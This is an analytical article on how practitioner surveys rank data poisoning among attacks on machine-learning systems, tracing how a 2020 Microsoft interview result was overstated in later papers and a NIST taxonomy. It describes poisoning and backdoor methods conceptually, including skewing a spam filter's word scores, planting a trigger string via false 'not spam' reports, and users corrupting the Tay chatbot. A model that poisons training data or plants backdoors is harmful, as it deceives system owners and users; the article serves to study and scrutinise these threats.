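# How Organizations Rank the Risk of Data Poisoning: What Practitioner Surveys Measure and How Far to Trust Them

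## What is data poisoning, and what does it mean to rank its risk?

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a machine-learning model's training data to make the model perform worse or behave as the attacker wants. It is studied in adversarial machine learning, the field that covers attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. Since 2020, academics and consulting firms have asked practitioners, the people who build, run or secure such systems at work, which of these attacks worry them. Poisoning came first on some of their lists and near the top of others, and people now cite the lists as evidence that companies fear it most. The strength of that evidence depends on what poisoning involves and exactly what the surveys asked.

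### How a spam filter learns, and how people attack it

In the training stage, a program adjusts a model until it fits a collection of examples. People then use the model on new inputs in the deployment stage. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), places poisoning in the training stage and most other attacks in deployment (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

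An email spam filter is a convenient example because its users supply the training data. When users press "report spam" or "not spam", they label a message. The provider runs a training program that identifies which features go with each label, and the resulting filter sorts incoming mail. Spam changes, so the provider retrains the filter every week or so on new reports.

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) reports experiments on SpamBayes, a free filter whose arithmetic is simple enough to follow by hand. For each word, SpamBayes takes the share of spam messages that contain it, s, and the share of legitimate messages that contain it, h, and scores the word as s / (s + h). It then moves the scores of rare words towards a preset value. A statistical test combines the scores of the most telling words into a message score between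 0 and 1. By default, the filter passes messages scoring up to 0.15, marks those above 0.9 as spam, and labels the rest "unsure".

Suppose the training set holds 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones, and the word "invoice" appears in 10 of the spam messages and 90 of the legitimate ones. The word's spam score is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.09), or 0.1, so it makes a message look legitimate. An attacker then sends 100 junk messages that all contain "invoice", and users correctly report them as spam. After retraining, 110 of 1,100 spam messages contain the word and its score rises to about 0.53, so it no longer helps real invoices get through. This is data poisoning, even though the attacker didn't break into any system and every message was labelled correctly.

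Attackers can also use poisoning to get bad content accepted as good. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes spammers who reported large amounts of spam to Gmail as "not spam", hoping to shift the line between good mail and bad. Gmail faced at least four large attempts like this between late November 2017 and early 2018.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. Attackers often plant one by poisoning the training data. A spammer might send thousands of harmless messages with an odd string of characters in the footer and have accomplices report them as "not spam". The retrained filter still catches ordinary spam, so nobody suspects a problem, but it lets through anything that contains the string. Some surveys list backdoors as a separate attack, which can divide the votes for poisoning between two options.

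In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the trained model unchanged and alters the input so that the model gets it wrong. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Bursztein recounts a case in which a spammer noticed that when an email carried the same attachment part several times, Gmail displayed only the last one. The spammer added a first part full of reputable web domains, which the spam filter would read but the recipient would never see.

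Model stealing means copying a model without consent, usually by querying it many times. A spammer could send the filter thousands of test messages, record how it classifies each one, and use the results to train a copy to practice on. In membership inference, an attacker uses the model's outputs to work out whether a given record, such as a confidential email, was in the training data. For a spam filter, that may be a minor leak. Vassilev and colleagues give the more serious example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where taking part is itself private information.

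Each of these attacks requires a certain kind of access. Security researchers record these requirements in a threat model, a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compares the standard ones. A poisoner has to alter training examples or their labels, whereas submitting inputs and seeing the outputs can be enough to evade or steal a model. So a firm that trains a model on its own records and then opens it to the public is exposed to evasion and theft, but much less to poisoning.

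### Likelihood and impact

Risk combines how likely an attack is with how much harm it would do. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), an interview study by a Microsoft team, describes it that way. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) points out that ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, calls for an assessment of both. An attack can rate very high on one and very low on the other.

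The SpamBayes experiment is a good guide to impact. Nelson and colleagues included whole dictionaries in their attack emails, so that the filter gave ordinary words in legitimate mail higher spam scores. With 101 attack emails, about 1% of a training set of 10,000, the filter misjudged so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing by keeping it on. They also tried a narrower attack, which a contractor might use to stop a client from receiving a rival's bid. An attacker who knew enough about the bid's wording could keep it out of the inbox 90% of the time. This attack does little damage to the filter as a whole but could greatly harm the rival.

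These results don't show how likely poisoning is, because the experiment assumed that the attacker's messages would reach the training set. A firm that trained its filter once, on an archive its own staff had checked, would suffer just as badly from a poisoned training set but is very unlikely to end up with one. Even when an attacker can add messages to the training set, the dictionary attack is conspicuous. When the attack emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail.

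For Gmail, by contrast, an attempt was almost certain, because spammers repeatedly tried to poison its filter. But a provider can reduce the effect of such attempts by limiting how much any one user's reports count and by testing each retrained filter on a fixed set of known messages before release. Bursztein recommends both measures, and describes the attempts but reports no damage from them.

Suppose that poisoning would cost a firm $1 million and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening this year, while evasion would cost it $2,000 and has a 50% chance. The expected loss is $1,000 in both cases, but the firm's security chief should rank poisoning first if asked which attack would hurt most and evasion first if asked which is likelier.

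### Five ways of asking

Surveys have put the question to practitioners in five main ways, and the same person could give poisoning a different rank under each.

A forced-choice question requires respondents to pick one item from a list. Kumar and colleagues went through eleven attacks with each organization and asked which "would affect your org the most". The answers show only what each respondent put first. If every respondent chose poisoning and would have named evasion next, evasion would score zero. Someone who thinks all eleven attacks are far-fetched still has to choose one. This question also asks about impact, so the most likely attack on the list could rightly come last.

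In a relevance rating, respondents score each threat separately on a fixed scale. In their 2022 questionnaire, Grosse and colleagues described each attack in two sentences, without naming it, and offered four answers from "irrelevant" to "very relevant", with other options for people who did not know or did not understand. Respondents can rate every threat high, or none, and researchers can compare the averages. But calling a threat relevant takes little effort, and "relevant" may mean likely to one person and damaging to another. To check how many respondents would call even an impossible threat relevant, the questionnaire included a decoy: training data that deletes a model before anyone has trained it.

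The same questionnaire began with an open question about the "most pressing security challenges" in the respondent's daily work. A threat that someone names before the survey has mentioned any is an unprompted concern, and is probably the closest a survey gets to what occupies people at work. But respondents may leave out a threat they would take seriously if reminded of it, and the researchers have to interpret answers like "data security", which could mean poisoning or a stolen laptop.

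A tick-all-that-apply list shows how many people share a concern, but not how strongly they feel it. The percentages can add up to far more than 100, and a long list can make everything look alarming. Capping the number of ticks helps a little. *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the consulting firm PwC surveyed 3,934 business and technology leaders between May and July 2026 and counted the attacks that respondents placed in their top five. The resulting figure doesn't show whether respondents ranked poisoning first or fifth.

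Surveys can also ask whether an attack has happened and report a victim rate, the share of respondents who say their organization has suffered one. A victim rate has the large advantage of concerning events rather than opinions, but it relies on victims noticing the attack and identifying it correctly. A backdoor may produce no symptoms until someone uses it. Respondents can also mistake an accident for an attack. One told Grosse and colleagues about something "kind of like a poisoning attack", in which a single over-represented family of malware had made a model worse, but then attributed it to a badly configured filter.

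### The puzzle

The answers to these questions are hard to reconcile. In the Microsoft interviews by Kumar and colleagues, 10 of 28 organizations picked poisoning in a forced choice, more than picked any other option. Poisoning also got the highest average rating from the 139 practitioners in the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues. In PwC's survey, more than half of the leaders who answered the question about AI-enabled attacks put poisoning in their top five. Yet a security analyst in the Microsoft interviews called attacks on models "futuristic" compared with phishing and malware, and only 6 of the 28 organizations were ready to assign staff to the problem. The 139 practitioners mentioned poisoning 7 times in their answers to the open question, and conventional security problems, such as access control, 35 times. Two of them described a poisoning incident.

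Outside the surveys, confirmed cases are also few. Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training, and they list only a handful of cases. Twitter users poisoned Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, in less than 24 hours in 2016. Spammers targeted Gmail, and someone fed near-copies of a piece of ransomware to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, which then misclassified the ransomware. All of these systems kept learning from data that strangers sent them. Critics of the academic literature say that real attackers do not currently need methods as complex as the published ones.

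The surveys' dates may explain some of the tension. The dismissive remarks come from surveys published in 2020 and 2022, and by mid-2026 half of the security and technology executives in PwC's sample ranked attacks on AI systems among their top five gaps in preparedness. Some of the views may also be compatible, since an attack could be the most harmful on the list if it happened and still not justify hiring anyone to prevent it.

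It matters which explanation is right because other people build on the rankings. Grosse and colleagues took the attacks for their 2022 questionnaire from the top of the Microsoft list, so they never asked respondents about attacks that had received no votes there, such as those on the machine-learning supply chain. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues still drew on the Microsoft interviews when they surveyed 12 professionals for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026). The rankings may also influence spending. According to Markovic, 84% of the security and finance leaders in PwC's survey expected cyber budgets to grow, with AI among the top priorities. A security chief who has to divide that money between protecting training data and patching servers may well consult a list of what other companies fear.

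Regulators and standards bodies face a similar choice. The EU's AI Act requires security assessments of AI systems, and an assessor has to decide which attacks to look for. NIST's guidance is voluntary. The January 2024 edition of its taxonomy (NIST, 2024) cited a Microsoft report, presumably the 2020 interviews, for the statement that poisoning is considered "the most critical vulnerability" of machine-learning systems in production. That statement is much stronger than the interview result, which was that poisoning was picked 10 times in answer to a question about impact. The March 2025 edition drops the sentence and notes only that poisoning has gained more attention in industry.

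## Where does the claim that companies fear poisoning most come from?

The claim goes back to one table in the Microsoft interview study by Kumar and colleagues, which appeared in February 2020. The table was a minor part of a paper about extending the Security Development Lifecycle, a standard process for building reliable software, to machine learning. Much of the paper covers practical gaps, such as how to score the severity of a flaw in a model and what evidence to collect after an attack. The abstract and conclusion don't mention poisoning. Their main finding is that most of the engineers and security staff interviewed lacked the means to protect a machine-learning system.

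### The interviews

The team interviewed two people at each of 28 organizations, one who developed machine-learning systems and one responsible for security. The team classed 22 of the organizations as working in security-sensitive fields. None were start-ups, and most had their headquarters in the US or Europe. The sample therefore leans towards established organizations with a lot to protect, and is a poor guide to how a ten-person company would have answered.

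The interviewers went through eleven attacks, and each organization picked the one that would affect it most. The list came from *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a catalogue by researchers at Microsoft and Harvard. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar was the lead author of both the catalogue and the interview study. The table shows the picks, with descriptions of the attacks adapted from the catalogue.

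| Attack | What the attacker does | Picks |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Contaminates the training phase to get a result of the attacker's choosing | 10 |
| Model stealing | Recreates a model by querying it | 6 |
| Model inversion | Recovers private features used in the model, through careful queries | 4 |
| Backdoored ML | Supplies a customer with a model that misbehaves when triggered | 4 |
| Membership inference | Finds out whether a record was in the training data | 3 |
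| Adversarial examples | Alters an input to get the desired response | 2 |
| Reprogramming | Uses crafted queries to make a system do a different task | 0 |
| Physical adversarial examples | Makes an object that fools a model, such as special eyewear against facial recognition | 0 |
| Malicious provider recovering training data | Queries a customer's model to extract the customer's data | 0 |
| Attack on the supply chain | Compromises a model while a customer is downloading it | 0 |
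| Exploiting software dependencies | Uses an ordinary software flaw against the system | 0 |

Poisoning has a clear lead over model stealing. Still, 10 of 28 is 36%, so most of the organizations chose something else.

The picks also add up to 29, although 28 organizations had one each, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The developer and the security analyst at one organization may have disagreed and the team counted both answers, or someone may have miscounted. Poisoning would still lead by three if it lost a pick, but the error could matter further down, where a single pick separates model inversion and backdoors from membership inference. It is also unclear how the two people at each organization arrived at one answer, since they could easily have had different attacks in mind.

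Siva Kumar and colleagues wrote the catalogue to give engineers, lawyers and policymakers a common vocabulary. Overlap between entries matters little for that purpose, but it does matter in a forced choice. The backdoor entry, for example, concerns a malicious company that supplies the model. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 100 papers on poisoning, treats backdoors as one kind of poisoning and includes attacks by an untrusted firm that a customer has hired to train a model. Under that definition, poisoning would have had more than ten picks.

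The list also includes only attacks on machine-learning systems. The catalogue has a second part, on failures that happen without an attacker, such as a model performing poorly in conditions unlike those in its training data. Interviewees couldn't choose any of these failures, or phishing. An organization could pick poisoning from the eleven and still consider an untested model or a stolen password more dangerous.

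### What the respondents knew

Only 5 of the 28 organizations had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Even if all five picked poisoning, about half of the ten picks for poisoning came from organizations without that knowledge. Many respondents therefore probably judged the attacks from what the interviewers had just told them.

Siva Kumar and colleagues had already noticed a related problem when they tried their catalogue out on teams across Microsoft and 23 outside partners, among others. Software developers and lawyers often translated an attack on a model into a familiar kind of attack, such as data theft. Someone who hears that an attacker contaminates the training phase may picture a hacker inside the company's database rather than a stranger pressing "not spam", and a company would defend against the two differently.

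However, people can judge the impact of an attack without knowing how it works. A bank's managers don't need to understand how someone would poison a credit model to see that a corrupted one could cost the bank a lot of money. The interviewers asked roughly about impact, so the participants' limited knowledge weakens their answers less than it would if the question were about likelihood.

The examples that respondents heard may also have mattered. For poisoning, the catalogue describes an experiment on a medical dataset used to predict doses of warfarin, an anticoagulant drug. Researchers added malicious records at a rate of 8%, and the predicted dose changed by about 75% for half of the patients. For reprogramming, the example is an image classifier that researchers repurposed to count squares. If the interviewers used these examples, they could help explain why poisoning got ten picks and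 reprogramming got none. But they can't be the whole explanation, because nobody picked physical adversarial examples, even though eyewear that defeats facial recognition is just as easy to imagine.

The paper's other findings suggest that "fear" may be the wrong word for the result. Of the 25 organizations counted on this point, 22 lacked suitable tools for securing their machine-learning systems. A frightened organization without such tools would presumably want to assign someone to the problem, yet only 6 of the 28 were ready to assign staff to adversarial machine learning at all. Ten had picked poisoning as the most damaging attack, so at least four of those weren't prepared to have anyone work on it. These findings don't contradict the ranking, which concerned impact, whereas the security analyst who called such attacks "futuristic" was talking about likelihood.

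### Tay and the question of privacy

Kumar and colleagues guess that poisoning ranked first because of Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users corrupted in 2016. They didn't test this, but it is plausible. Tay was a highly public failure, and Microsoft employees were asking the questions. The catalogue also gives Tay as one of its two examples of poisoning, which may have reminded respondents who had forgotten it.

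If the guess is right, the ranking partly reflects publicity. According to the catalogue, Tay's attackers needed only the access of an ordinary Twitter user. Companies whose training data is closed to outsiders are much less exposed to this kind of attack, even if their staff remember the same headlines.

There are other explanations, and in some of them the respondents may have had good reasons for their choice. Companies often train malware detectors on files that anyone can submit, including attackers (NIST, 2025). Any security companies among the 22 organizations in sensitive fields would therefore have had good reason to pick poisoning, whether or not they had heard of Tay. Poisoning can also be hard to undo. Microsoft was able to suspend Tay, but Kumar and colleagues doubt that every organization could do the same, particularly with models that run on equipment in the field. An organization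 with this in mind would be right to rate the impact of poisoning highly. We would need each organization's reasons to tell these explanations apart, but the table records only the picks.

The paper also states that organizations seem to care most about attacks that could lead to a breach of privacy. This is hard to reconcile with the table, because the catalogue classes poisoning as a threat to integrity, meaning that someone alters a system without authorization. It classes model inversion, membership inference and model stealing as threats to confidentiality. Together, these three got more picks than poisoning, which may explain the statement about privacy, or the statement may reflect a general impression from the conversations. Either way, the paper contains two different accounts of what organizations care about most, and the account that spread is the one about poisoning.

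### How the wording changed

According to the table, ten of the 28 organizations interviewed picked poisoning from a list of eleven attacks as the one that would affect them most. Most later works shorten this, usually into a stronger claim.

The change began within months, when *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) called poisoning the "number one concern" of industry practitioners in its abstract. That phrase fairly describes the most common answer but leaves out how few organizations gave it. The introduction goes further, saying that the 28 organizations are "significantly more afraid" of poisoning than of other attacks on machine learning. The interviewers had asked about impact, not fear, and each organization gave only a first choice, so the interviews did not measure how much more any of them feared poisoning than the next attack on the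 list.

Schwarzschild and colleagues spend the rest of the paper testing whether the fear is justified. They first reproduced four published poisoning attacks on image classifiers under the original experimental conditions, where the attacks succeeded between 69% and 92% of the time. Then they changed the conditions one at a time. One attack, called feature collision, subtly alters training images so that the model's internal representation of them closely resembles that of an image the attacker wants it to misclassify. Its success rate fell from 92% to 51% when the victim's training included random flips and crops of the images, a routine step missing from the original experiments. Another attack, convex polytope, surrounds the target with several altered images instead of making each one resemble it. Its success rate fell from 88% to 19%. A backdoor attack that had worked 69% of the time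 dropped to as little as 18% against a more widely used type of network. So a paper that helped to spread the claim also gave reasons to doubt that the academic attacks of the time would work as well in practice as in the published experiments.

By 2022, papers were making the claim without mentioning the 28 organizations. Cinà and colleagues write that "poisoning is the largest concern for ML deployment in industry", citing the Microsoft interviews and a second work. This wording covers all of industry, including start-ups, and could easily be taken to mean that poisoning worries companies more than anything else about using machine learning. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022), which connects poisoning with the regulation of AI, calls it "the most feared threat faced today". To a reader thinking about what the law should require, an unqualified "threat" covers much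 more than eleven attacks on models.

Cinà and colleagues next say that poisoning already happens in practice, and their first example is the chatbot Tay. If Kumar and colleagues are right about why their respondents picked poisoning, the evidence that companies are worried and the evidence that attacks are real both come largely from Tay, so they are less independent than they look.

Kathrin Grosse, a co-author of that review, was also the lead author of the 2022 questionnaire paper, in which she and her colleagues describe the Microsoft study as interviews with 28 organizations "whose largest concern were poisoning attacks". This description does give the sample size, but it makes it sound as though all 28 organizations ranked poisoning first.

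The strongest wording is the phrase "the most critical vulnerability" in the January 2024 edition of the NIST taxonomy. The attached reference confirms that the "Microsoft report" it relies on is the 2020 interview study. Whether a system is vulnerable depends on where its training data comes from and who can change it, but the interviewers asked people for their opinions about attacks and didn't inspect the systems. Calling the study a Microsoft report also makes the opinion sound like Microsoft's, when it came from ten of the organizations that Microsoft's staff interviewed.

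A blog post about the NIST document by the security company Venafi says, quoting NIST's phrase, that Microsoft itself had "dubbed" poisoning the most critical vulnerability. The post thus presents a choice made by ten organizations as Microsoft's own technical verdict.

These citations shouldn't count as separate endorsements of the ranking, because the people involved overlap a good deal. Alina Oprea, for instance, co-wrote both the NIST taxonomy and *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, and NIST based its classification of poisoning attacks on the framework in that review. Such overlap isn't improper in a small field, but a policymaker who finds the claim in a government publication, two academic articles and a company blog may believe that four groups have looked into it.

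Anderson probably cited the Microsoft study's other main result in a February 2021 talk, *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021). He said that in "a recent survey" almost 90% of corporations and government entities reported that they weren't equipped to protect their models. He didn't name the survey, but the Microsoft study's 22 of 25 is 88%, and Hyrum Anderson worked at Microsoft and is the first person Kumar and colleagues thank in their acknowledgements. He used the figure to argue that academic research was a poor match for what businesses needed. He also described a Microsoft exercise in attacking machine learning systems, in which ordinary measures such as access control were still the most important protection. Someone who knew the Microsoft study only from this talk would think of missing skills and basic security, and would have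 no reason to single out poisoning.

More recent citations are milder. When NIST dropped the phrase in March 2025, it still cited the interviews to support its remark about growing attention in industry, although one round of interviews can't show that attention has increased. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (Gulciftci and Gursoy, 2025) lists the Microsoft study first among its sources for calling poisoning an important threat, without mentioning a survey or a ranking. The study has become a convenient citation for explaining why poisoning matters before presenting defences. It gives some support for "important", since ten organizations put poisoning first, but no evidence about the particular attack that the paper defends against.

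Kakkad and colleagues (2026) leave out the ranking and cite the Microsoft interviews for the finding that most machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure their systems. Kumar and colleagues put this finding in their own abstract, and it is more robust than the ranking. Only 5 of 28 organizations had a working knowledge of the field, so nine more would need to have had it before it was no longer true that most lacked it. Poisoning, however, would lose first place if three of the ten organizations that chose it had chosen model stealing instead.

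## Did later academic surveys confirm the ranking?

Later academic surveys confirmed the ranking only in part. Poisoning again ranked first among attacks on machine learning in the questionnaire that Grosse and colleagues gave to 139 practitioners. But the order of the questions and the scoring of missing answers may account for much of its lead, and few respondents mentioned poisoning before they read a description of it. The academic surveys of 2025 and 2026 are much smaller, and only one compares poisoning with other attacks.

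### Who answered the questionnaire

The questionnaire was anonymous and had 32 questions. The team didn't pay respondents, to avoid attracting people who only wanted the money. They began with their own contacts, then advertised on social media, but found that direct messages worked better, so they joined online communities of practitioners and wrote to members individually. One of these communities had formed around the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library for attacking and defending models, so people interested in the subject are probably overrepresented in the sample. Another nine people looked at the questionnaire and declined, saying that they knew too little, had never encountered the topic or didn't find it relevant to their area. Their absence would also tend to raise the level of concern the survey recorded.

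A peer-reviewed journal published the survey by Grosse and colleagues in 2023. Machine-learning engineers, machine-learning researchers and data scientists each made up between a fifth and a quarter of the sample. About 22% of respondents worked in organizations with fewer than 50 employees, whereas the Microsoft team had interviewed no start-ups. Well under half worked on models that had been in production for a year or more, and 35 were academics with no industry experience. Quite a few respondents were therefore judging attacks on systems not yet in use.

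### What respondents named without a prompt

Almost everyone answered the first question, the open one about pressing security challenges. Two of the researchers sorted the answers into categories, and one answer could fall into several. They counted 52 mentions of data issues, such as leaks and the handling of patient records, and 35 of ordinary security problems. They also counted 21 mentions of attacks specific to machine learning, 20 of organizational problems, 16 of privacy and 10 of general machine-learning problems, such as models that nobody can explain.

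Of the 21 mentions of attacks on machine learning, 7 were of poisoning, 3 of evasion and 1 of model stealing. The rest were more general. So poisoning led even when respondents had no list in front of them. This may support the ranking better than the ratings do, since the wording or order of a list could not have influenced the answers. But the numbers are very small, with poisoning accounting for about 5% of all mentions. Another 17 answers said only something like "data security". Even if all of those respondents meant poisoning, the total would be 24, still fewer than the mentions of ordinary security.

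Grosse and colleagues remark that respondents brought up ordinary security even though the question was about adversarial machine learning. That seems slightly unfair, because the question asked about "daily work" as well as AI systems and didn't mention attacks on models, so a stolen password was a valid answer. One respondent did compare the two kinds of attack, writing that traditional attacks also apply to AI and "still seem to be most prevalent".

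Before describing any attacks, the team also asked respondents to rate the risk of an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months. 17.2% rated it high or very high, and 49.6% rated it low or very low.

### How poisoning came out on top

Respondents then read descriptions of five real attacks and the decoy, one at a time. After rating each one, they explained their rating in a text box. The descriptions mostly left out the attacks' names, although the one for backdoors contained the word "backdoor".

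The table lists the items in the order respondents saw them. The average ratings come from the paper's appendix. The next two columns count the written explanations from people who rated the attack relevant or irrelevant. The team analysed these explanations for four of the attacks.

| Item | Average rating | Explanations, relevant | Explanations, irrelevant | Share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
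| Poisoning | 2.37 | 69 | 51 | 58% |
| Evasion | 1.99 | 54 | 49 | 52% |
| Backdoor | 1.76 | – | – | – |
| Decoy | 0.26 | – | – | – |
| Membership inference | 1.71 | 45 | 45 | 50% |
| Model stealing | 1.71 | 45 | 40 | 53% |

Grosse and colleagues say their results confirm the Microsoft finding that companies fear poisoning most, but they are more cautious in the appendix. There they tested poisoning against each of the other attacks, and it scored significantly higher every time, though only just in the case of evasion (p = 0.05). They declined to report this as a finding because everyone had seen the attacks in the same order, with poisoning first, and they assumed that respondents had given lower ratings later on because they were tired. They acknowledge that poisoning may really be the most feared attack, but they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

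The order of the questions may well have affected the ranking. Apart from the decoy, the averages never rise from one item to the next, so the ranking of the real attacks matches the order of the questions, with a tie at the end. The number of written explanations also falls from 120 for poisoning to 85 for model stealing, as one would expect if respondents were losing patience. But tiredness can't explain everything, since respondents gave the decoy a far lower average than the two attacks that came after it.

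The scoring adds to the problem because the averages include respondents who said they didn't know or didn't understand, or who left the question blank. The four proper answers appear to score from 1 to 4, so the decoy's average of 0.26 is possible only if a missing rating counted as less than 1. The paper doesn't give the value, but a table for another question in the same appendix lists −1 below its lowest proper answer. An attack that many people skipped or didn't understand would therefore get a low average, even if everyone who rated it was worried.

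Counting missing ratings as −1 could be enough to produce poisoning's whole lead. Suppose that 90% of respondents rated poisoning and 75% rated model stealing, and that both attacks averaged 2.7 among those who rated them. With each missing rating counted as −1, the averages would be about 2.33 for poisoning and 1.78 for model stealing, very close to the published 2.37 and 1.71. The lead also looks weak in the written explanations. Among people who gave one, 58% had called poisoning relevant, compared with 50% to 53% for the other three attacks. Poisoning is still first, but these groups are so small that the differences could easily be chance.

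The two studies agree on little besides first place. Model stealing came second in the Microsoft interviews but ties for last here, while evasion had the fewest picks of these five attacks in the interviews and comes second here. If both studies were measuring a stable opinion across the industry, it would be odd for those two attacks to move so far while the top one stayed the same. The two teams asked different questions, so some disagreement is to be expected, but that also makes their agreement about first place weaker confirmation than it looks.

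### The decoy

The decoy's average was significantly lower than every real attack's, as the team wanted. They left the item out of the rest of their analysis, noting that some participants had still reported high concern about it.

It is hard to work out how many respondents rated the decoy. If missing ratings were counted as −1, the published average and spread imply that only about a third rated it, with an average between 2.3 and 3.0, about the same as for a real attack. If they were counted as −2, about 60% rated it, with an average below 2. In the first case, people who didn't understand the decoy mostly said so, but those who rated it took an impossible threat quite seriously. In the second, most people recognized that the threat wasn't real.

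The decoy was also a little unfair. Its first sentence describes altering training data to delete an untrained model, but in its second, a pattern in the data "will delete the model after training". A hurried reader could take this for a strange poisoning attack and reasonably call it relevant.

### Why respondents called poisoning relevant or irrelevant

The written explanations are perhaps the most useful part of the survey, because they show what people had in mind when they chose a rating. The most common reason for calling poisoning relevant, given 10 times, was the respondent's own application. One person used AI for security and considered tampered training data "one of the best ways for attackers to evade the system". Nine replies mentioned the effect on the model's performance, and nine gave no real argument (one was just "yes"). Fewer mentioned wrong decisions, financial loss or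 unfair bias in the model.

Respondents who called poisoning irrelevant most often said that outsiders couldn't reach their data (14 replies). "No one can access the training samples," wrote one. Nine said that the attack didn't fit their use of machine learning, including one whose data came from the organization's own clinical studies. Eight doubted that anyone would bother. Others relied on people checking the data (5) or on another defence (5).

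People who called poisoning relevant tended to write about the harm it would do, while those who called it irrelevant tended to write about how unlikely it was. Few in the first group argued that an attack was coming. Five said that an attacker was credible, and three said that they had encountered the attack. Few in the second group said that poisoned data would be harmless. The two views are compatible, since a firm with well-guarded data could consider poisoning harmful but unlikely.

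Respondents who thought an attack on their AI systems was more likely in the next year rated poisoning and evasion significantly higher. Having experienced a circumvention made no significant difference to the ratings.

Some respondents who called poisoning relevant may have been worried about bad data in general, whether or not anyone had tampered with it. The team labels nine of their explanations "safety". For evasion, the team used this label for replies that treated the problem as something other than a security issue, such as a model fitting its training data too closely. This reading assumes that the label means the same for poisoning.

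Practitioners' reasons for concern were sometimes clearer for other attacks. For membership inference, 21 replies cited a data breach, twice as many as cited any single reason for poisoning. Practitioners evidently understand what a data breach is and why it is harmful.

### What respondents had experienced

Twenty-four respondents (17.3%) said they had experienced a circumvention of their AI systems. The descriptions don't support quoting this figure as the share of practitioners who have suffered an attack on a model.

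| What the respondent described | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Attack unrelated to machine learning | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

The unrelated attacks included criminals using a company's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Two of the three evasion cases involved self-driving vehicles misreading images, and the people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. In the third, job seekers spammed a recruitment system to find out what worked.

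One of the two poisoning reports says only that someone had retrained systems to give false outputs. In the other, a partner company's employees who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and would "either stall or sabotage the labeling effort". Stalling only slows the work, but deliberately mislabelling data is poisoning. These employees already had access to the data, so they did not need the subtle methods in the academic literature. Keeping outsiders away from the data would not have stopped them either, though respondents most often gave this as their reason for feeling safe.

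Two poisoning victims out of 139 is a rate of 1.4%. The true rate in this sample could be higher, because the team asked only about the most severe incident and 17 of the 24 had experienced more than one. The nine unclear replies might also include a case or two. A few people mentioned further experience of poisoning when explaining their ratings, but one had seen it in a penetration test, a simulated attack that a company arranges to find its own weaknesses.

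### Does knowing more make people more concerned?

Grosse and colleagues found that respondents who reported knowledge of adversarial machine learning were significantly more concerned about every real attack. The 40 respondents in this group said they had taken a lecture or an intensive course in the subject.

| Item | Average, course (40) | Average, no course (99) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
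| Poisoning | 2.88 | 2.17 | 0.71 |
| Evasion | 2.65 | 1.73 | 0.92 |
| Backdoor | 2.38 | 1.51 | 0.87 |
| Membership inference | 2.40 | 1.42 | 0.98 |
| Model stealing | 2.35 | 1.44 | 0.91 |
| Decoy | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.37 |

The difference for the decoy wasn't significant, so the course-takers weren't simply more worried about everything. But the way missing ratings were handled makes the result hard to interpret. People who have never studied these attacks are more likely to answer that they don't understand the description, and that answer lowers their group's average. Part of the gap may therefore come from differences in understanding rather than concern.

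Poisoning has the smallest gap of the five real attacks. Its lead over evasion is 0.44 among people without a course and 0.23 among people with one. This fits the idea that poisoning ranks high partly because it is easy to understand. Anyone who works with data knows that bad data makes a bad model, whereas membership inference takes some explaining. The 15 respondents who worked for security companies are another partial exception to the ranking. They gave poisoning and backdoors the same average rating, 3.0, while everyone else rated backdoors at 1.6.

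The direction of the link is also unclear, as Grosse and colleagues acknowledge. Learning about attacks may make people worry, or worried people may sign up for courses. People who had taken a course didn't give a significantly higher estimate of the risk of being attacked in the next year, or report more past incidents. So the people who know most about these attacks take them more seriously, but there is no sign that they are more exposed.

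### The 2026 comparison of industry and academia

Kakkad and colleagues also report that people with more expertise are more concerned, but their evidence doesn't support this. They surveyed 12 professionals online, paying each $5 for ten minutes. They recruited participants through their university's alumni network and at a conference for women in cybersecurity in March 2023. The study appeared in 2026, but some of the answers may be about three years older.

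The result on poisoning comes from the eight participants who had worked with neural networks. Five chose the statement that an attacker might poison the training data with a mass of malicious examples, two chose evasion, and one chose reverse engineering of the model. The question was which statement "could be true about any Neural Network", and all of them could. Because the question was about what is possible, the five votes are not evidence that anyone was worried about poisoning. The sample is also so small that poisoning would have lost its lead if two of those five had chosen evasion instead.

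The same participants could describe vulnerabilities they had found in real projects. Their answers fell under privacy, information security, reverse engineering, embedded systems and feature extraction. Poisoning wasn't one of the categories, although it was among the threats they wanted companies to protect datasets from. As with the 139 practitioners, poisoning was more prominent on a list than in people's accounts of their own work.

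The "expertise effect" is the claim that participants with experience or education in cybersecurity, or education in privacy, were more concerned about attacks on machine learning. The tables behind it sort participants by how relevant they considered security to machine learning, from "extremely" downwards, rather than by how concerned they were about attacks.

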